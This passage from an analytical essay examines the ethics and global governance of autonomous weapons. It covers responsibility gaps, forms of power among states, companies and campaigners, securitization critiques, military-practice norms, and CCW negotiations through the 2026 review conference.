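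Tracing directly answers Sparrow's gap, but its condition is demanding. Where nobody can satisfy it, the system isn't under meaningful human control and Sparrow's objection stands. The account also extends beyond war to self-driving cars. The same problem arises in the wider ethics of AI, and in 2004 Andreas Matthias had written of a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in general.

The account is awkward for campaigners because it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A highly autonomous weapon could meet its conditions if the weapon tracked the right reasons and someone answered for it. A system can also be under meaningful human control and still serve evil ends. And the account leaves open whether the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's reasons count. Philosophers can argue about who *ought* to decide this, but in practice states, armies and companies will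 compete to settle it, which makes Hynek and Solovyeva's kind of analysis useful again.

### Explaining a moral view and justifying it

A history of how an ethical claim gained influence cannot replace an assessment of the arguments for it, because a claim can be true or false whether people accept it for good reasons or bad ones. Even if Hynek and Solovyeva's analysis is entirely right, and opposition to autonomous weapons spread because a small group of scholars found an effective way to describe them, Sparrow's premise about just war could still be true. Likewise, Arkin's argument is convenient for armies that want robots, but that is no evidence against it.

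How people came to their opinions can still matter indirectly. If people oppose autonomous weapons mainly because of films about robot uprisings, their number is weak evidence that they are right. Public opinion also has some legal weight here. The Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, refers to the dictates of public conscience in cases that treaties don't cover, and opponents of the weapons cite polls in support of a ban. Anyone who wants to use public conscience as a legal standard has reason to ask who shaped it and how.

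In a later argument, Sparrow allows that what counts as respect for an enemy may be partly a matter of convention. If so, a campaign that persuaded the world to see killing by machine as degrading could help to make it degrading, much as a gesture becomes an insult once enough people take it as one. Productive power would then change some of the moral facts. It wouldn't change whether a weapon kills more civilians, because that doesn't depend on convention.

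In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) is concerned with a change in what people regard as ethics. She argues that the status of ethics has gradually eroded as computational rationality has spread through human affairs, and she recalls Norbert Wiener's warning from the 1950s that one group of people might use the logic of computing machines to control others. Her criticism fits Arkin's project well, because he treats ethics as something engineers can program and test. It may also apply to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who want to turn moral aims into design requirements, although they keep responsibility with people. Hynek and Solovyeva's categories can describe this change as an effect of productive power, but calling it an erosion, as Schwarz does, also requires a view of what ethics should be, which a taxonomy of power doesn't contain.

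An analysis of power can support a moral conclusion if someone adds a moral premise. Tetyana Krupiy, whose work Vincent discusses, also draws on Foucault, but does so to decide who should answer for crimes committed with autonomous weapons. Krupiy traces how training, communication and hierarchy shape what people in an organisation think they can do, and assigns responsibility to those with "control over the deliberative process of the collective". These include military leaders and senior executives of the companies that supply essential software. Krupiy's moral premise is that whoever shapes a group's decisions must answer for them. With the same premise, Hynek and Solovyeva's account of who has which kind of power could help identify people missing from Sparrow's list of programmer, officer and machine.

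## States, companies and the prospects of regulation

Vincent writes that Hynek and Solovyeva's article studies each party's power through its position on a ban. Among states, institutional power is the easiest to observe, because the CCW decides by consensus. In *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) write that the United States and Russia treat this rule as a de facto veto. A government can use this veto without threatening anyone or winning an argument. Russia calls the CCW "an optimal forum" for the subject, and Bode and colleagues expect Russia to stay out of any forum where it couldn't block proposals.

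Structural power helps explain why China, unlike other major weapons producers, says it wants a ban. Bode and colleagues trace this position to China's rivalry with the United States, which many Chinese analysts see as ahead in military robotics. A country that thinks it is behind has an interest in a ban because it would hold back the leader. Chinese diplomats warn that more advanced states could use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony".

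China is also developing weapons that need little human intervention, and its definition of a lethal AWS leaves it free to continue. In 2018 it listed five features that such a weapon must have, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so a ban on it would restrict China very little.

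The United States has had more influence on the vocabulary of the debate, which is a form of productive power. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American delegates promoted this phrase in Geneva, stressed that it was flexible, and offered existing air defence systems such as Phalanx and Aegis as models of appropriate interaction between people and machines. If other states accept those models, they will judge new weapons against ones the US already owns.

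In their 2023 article on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Solovyeva and Hynek write that UN officials and the European Parliament lend the campaigners "formal institutional power". In 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", and the Parliament urged EU governments to work towards negotiations. The article uses the term more loosely than Barnett and Duvall do. Neither UN officials nor the Parliament have a vote in the CCW, so they can't use its rules against anyone. Their statements are closer to the symbolic kind of compulsory power, which NGOs use when they shame a government.

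### Companies and their governments

Hynek and Solovyeva analyse companies in terms of structural and compulsory power, according to Vincent. They find American firms inconsistent, or even hypocritical, about the ethics of autonomous weapons, although other participants in the debate often regard the companies as experts. They also suggest that Russian and Chinese firms would find it difficult to act independently of the state.

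Vincent objects that this account makes the companies look weaker than they are, partly because it concentrates on their ethical positions and says less about what they are able to do. In her view they have three of the four kinds of power:

- **Compulsory power.** The largest companies can stay profitable without military contracts, so a united refusal could stop a weapons project or at least slow it down. Even one company's refusal puts symbolic pressure on a government. Japan's SoftBank and the Dutch firm VisionLabs have said they will not make lethal autonomous weapons.
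- **Structural power.** Armed forces increasingly consult technology companies and depend on what they build.
- **Productive power.** Many people believe that these companies are more competent than governments, so their statements about AI carry weight.

Vincent considers institutional power the least relevant kind, because companies are rarely major players at meetings like those of the CCW.

Hynek and Solovyeva's main evidence for compulsory power comes from Google. The company worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018, after its employees protested, it decided not to renew the contract. That October it dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying the work could conflict with its values.

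Neither refusal stopped the Pentagon, and Microsoft won the cloud contract a year later. Vincent cites a *Forbes* report that by 2021 startups, some of them backed by Google itself, were building AI tools for Maven. She concedes that rivals usually bid for whatever a company gives up. Bode and colleagues also conclude that the protests did not stop cooperation between the Pentagon and the industry, and led to more coordinated efforts to speed up American AI.

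Google soon returned to military work. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose it, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which replaced the contract Google had declined to bid for. Cloud computing is not a weapon, so Google could accept this work and still refuse to build weapons, but Hynek and Solovyeva's charge of inconsistency looks fair.

More recent events are worse for Vincent's argument. According to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of their AI at the start of 2024, and all four had changed course within a year. Some moved quickly to sign partnerships with defence contractors. So in early 2024 several leading companies had the kind of common position Vincent hoped for, but it didn't last. She was probably right that they could afford to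 refuse military money, but it doesn't follow that they would want to. According to Jacobin, a socialist magazine, the money was too tempting.

The episode is a limited test, because a company can work for an army and still refuse particular uses of its product, including autonomous weapons. It also doesn't count against Vincent's claim about structural power, since the Pentagon wanted these companies because it needed what they make. But in Barnett and Duvall's theory, structural power shapes interests as well as capacities. A company that becomes a military supplier gains an interest in further contracts and may then change its policy without anyone ordering it to. This explains the change better than hypocrisy does. It also narrows the contrast with Russia and China, since many American companies ended up working with their government even though they had more freedom to refuse.

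### Over-securitization

None of this explains why the Campaign, which had grown to almost two hundred organisations by late 2022, has not secured a treaty. Solovyeva and Hynek blame its strategy, though they say they do not oppose the case for a ban. They start from the theory of securitization, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed in Copenhagen. To securitize an issue is to present it as "an existential threat, requiring emergency measures". Solovyeva and Hynek call overstating the urgency *over-securitization*, and say it need not be deliberate. They describe two mechanisms by which it happened to autonomous weapons.

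The first is *hybridization*. As more kinds of people join a campaign and produce knowledge about the threat, that knowledge becomes less consistent. More than 4,500 researchers signed an open letter in 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and the heads of over a hundred AI and robotics companies signed another in 2017. Health professionals, UN officials, journalists and dozens of governments also took up the cause. Solovyeva and Hynek worry that scientists who campaign lose their impartiality and therefore the authority that made them useful.

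Hynek and Solovyeva found that supporters of a ban contradicted each other on basic points. The Dutch peace organisation PAX said that killer robots did not yet exist, while the group Stop Autonomous Weapons said they were "already here". Some sources described the weapons as controlled by AI, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that they did not necessarily use it. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, also note that it is often unclear which technologies people mean by the term. Opponents of a ban used this confusion. Russia argued in 2017 that there were no working samples to discuss, and China asked in 2018 for a technical definition first.

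The second mechanism is *grafting*, a term that Solovyeva and Hynek take from Richard Price's work on landmines. Campaigners attach a new norm to one that people already accept, as opponents of landmines did with the taboo on chemical weapons. With autonomous weapons they attached it to many things at once:

- **Fear of AI in general.** Stephen Hawking had warned that full AI might end the human race.
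- **Algorithmic bias.** Some campaigners warned that the weapons could select people by ethnicity.
- **Weapons of mass destruction.** The 2017 video *Slaughterbots* showed swarms of small drones killing on a large scale.
- **Science fiction.** News reports used pictures from *The Terminator*.

Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge that campaigners tried to prevent the comparison with science fiction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that he had asked journalists to stop using science-fiction imagery and had "failed miserably". The imagery still gave the campaigners' opponents an easy reply. In 2020 the American official Christopher Ford asked who wouldn't oppose killer robots if the term meant Skynet, the malevolent computer network in the Terminator films, and then denied that the world was heading there.

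Solovyeva and Hynek think this is why stigma worked against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers but will not work against autonomous weapons. A blinding laser is a specific weapon with a well-defined effect, permanent blindness, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad and complicated category that some people expect to reduce civilian casualties. Solovyeva and Hynek therefore suggest that an expert-led debate that aims for the lowest common denominator may be the better model.

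Hynek and Solovyeva document the contradictions well, but it is harder to show that these caused the campaign's failure. Their evidence consists of public statements they selected to illustrate the two mechanisms, and it cannot establish that a more careful campaign would have changed any government's policy. Russia's record suggests that it would not have. Bode and colleagues point out that Russian delegates called autonomous weapons speculative while praising the precision of autonomy in existing weapons. A government that uses both arguments probably has reasons for opposing a treaty that would remain even if the weapons were better defined.

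The comparison with earlier weapons has a similar problem. Opponents of landmines also exaggerated, and their phrase "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion" is a clear case of grafting. Solovyeva and Hynek concede that many earlier campaigns also involved a wide range of actors, but reply that those weapons were easier to define. If so, the complexity of autonomous weapons explains much of the difference by itself.

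The choice of forum may explain even more. Supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions negotiated them outside the CCW, where they didn't need the consent of every military power. Of the three earlier bans, only the one on blinding lasers had to be agreed under the consensus rule that has stopped a treaty on autonomous weapons. The other two suggest that the Campaign needed a government willing to lead negotiations outside the CCW, as Canada had done on landmines, and didn't need to persuade Washington or Moscow.

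### Norms from military practice

Solovyeva and Hynek concentrate on what people say about autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) think that what armed forces do with the weapons matters at least as much. They define a norm as a shared idea of what is appropriate, whether or not it is written into law. Armies form such ideas as they design, test and use weapons, often long before diplomats or the public discuss them. They give the example of targeted killing, which some states came to treat as acceptable once they had armed drones, although states never agreed to a new rule on it.

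In an earlier paper that Vincent summarises, Bode and Huelss distinguish procedural norms, which concern what works inside an organisation such as an army (for example, speed or an advantage over the enemy), from fundamental norms, which concern what is lawful and publicly acceptable. The two influence each other, but procedural norms can take hold while the argument about fundamental norms continues.

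Bode and colleagues apply this idea to air defence systems, which for decades have used some automation to target aircraft and missiles under human supervision. They argue that to have meaningful control, the operator would need to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation and be able to question the system's output. They conclude that operators do not meet these conditions in practice, when they often have only a short time to veto an attack. Armies have nevertheless come to regard this level of control as normal, without any government announcing the change or any treaty conference debating it.

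This challenges Hynek and Solovyeva's emphasis on framing, but it doesn't require a different concept of power, since Bode and colleagues themselves refer to "the productive power of practice". If routine use can shape what everyone takes for granted, productive power also operates in weapons laboratories and command posts, and an analyst who studies only speeches and campaign videos will miss much of it. Bode and Huelss dislike the science-fiction image of the weapons for a related reason. They worry that it makes people wait for a humanoid monster while more ordinary automation spreads. Solovyeva and Hynek worry instead that it makes the campaigners easy to dismiss.

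Military use of a weapon may establish a norm, but it may also provoke people to reject one. Bode and Huelss recount that states banned or regulated chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and submarines only after using them in war. Armies used gas on a large scale in the First World War, for example, and most governments later came to regard it as unacceptable. Bode and Huelss's theory explains the drawback of waiting for a treaty, but it is less useful for predicting which of the two outcomes military use will produce.

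For this reason Bode and colleagues want legal rules soon, and argue that the leading military powers don't have to agree to them first. They see two ways to negotiate rules outside the CCW. States could take the issue to the UN General Assembly, which can act by a two-thirds majority, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and the nuclear ban treaty in 2017. Or a group of states could set up separate negotiations, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions. Either way, one or more governments would have to lead, perhaps from the Global South.

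Such a treaty would probably not bind the main producers of the weapons at first. Bode and colleagues argue that it could still help to delegitimise the weapons and make them more politically damaging to use. The nuclear ban treaty is a discouraging precedent, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The landmine treaty is a more encouraging one, although some of its members have started to leave. The choice is between stricter rules that the United States and Russia would reject and weaker ones that they might accept.

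### From the 2021 conference to the 2026 mandate

In December 2021, the CCW's review conference told the expert group to continue its work and "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", but did not commit states to negotiating a treaty. Bode and colleagues report that Russian procedural demands delayed this work in 2022. That October, 70 states told the General Assembly that they favoured a combination of prohibitions and regulations. The ICRC had proposed a similar combination, with a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to target people, and limits on the targets, location and duration of use for all others.

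By the autumn of 2026 support had grown considerably. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries had voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject. Two plans for the next review conference were already circulating. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (a binding addition to the CCW) in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

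The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), it gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate "an international instrument". The decision kept Schialer's timetable but dropped the commitment to a protocol. States will wait until the text is drafted to decide whether it should be binding.

The United States had preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained, as it had for years, that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. JURIST lists the seven countries on the other side as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

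The conference's outcome fits the abstract of *Operations of power in autonomous weapon systems*, which describes attempts at a ban and resistance to them as growing together. It also illustrates institutional power. A large majority wanted more than the conference agreed to, but the consensus rule allowed a few objectors to remove one important commitment from the text.

Solovyeva and Hynek's 2023 article has held up less well. They were right that no ban would follow soon, and an instrument that may turn out to be voluntary looks much like their lowest common denominator. But if exaggeration had discredited the cause among governments in general, support should have stagnated. Thirty states favoured a pre-emptive ban in 2020. In November 2026 Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because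 a binding instrument need not be a complete ban and, according to JURIST, the 98 include states that are merely open to negotiating one. Even so, the growth suggests that the campaigners' message did not put off most governments. The ones it failed to persuade had strong military reasons to refuse. The new mandate also isn't quite the detached expert debate that Solovyeva and Hynek proposed, since the "governmental experts" represent their governments.

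Bode and colleagues thought the war in Ukraine and competition between the great powers made change in the CCW unlikely soon. This was too pessimistic, since its members have at least agreed to draft something after more than a decade of discussion. The other half of their argument, about negotiating outside the CCW, remains untested. The 163 votes in October were more than two thirds of the UN's members, so a majority for negotiations in the General Assembly seems possible, although voting for a resolution is much easier for a government than accepting limits on its weapons. But the seven countries that led the effort in 2026 sought a protocol inside the CCW, and as of early December nobody had called a separate conference, as Canada did for landmines.

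The wording on human control in the 2028 draft will test Bode and Huelss's view. If the draft requires only the human judgment a commander considers appropriate, and accepts present air defence systems as the model, diplomats will have adopted a rule already set by military practice. If it requires more human control than armies do now, states will have used the treaty process to change a norm that practice had established.
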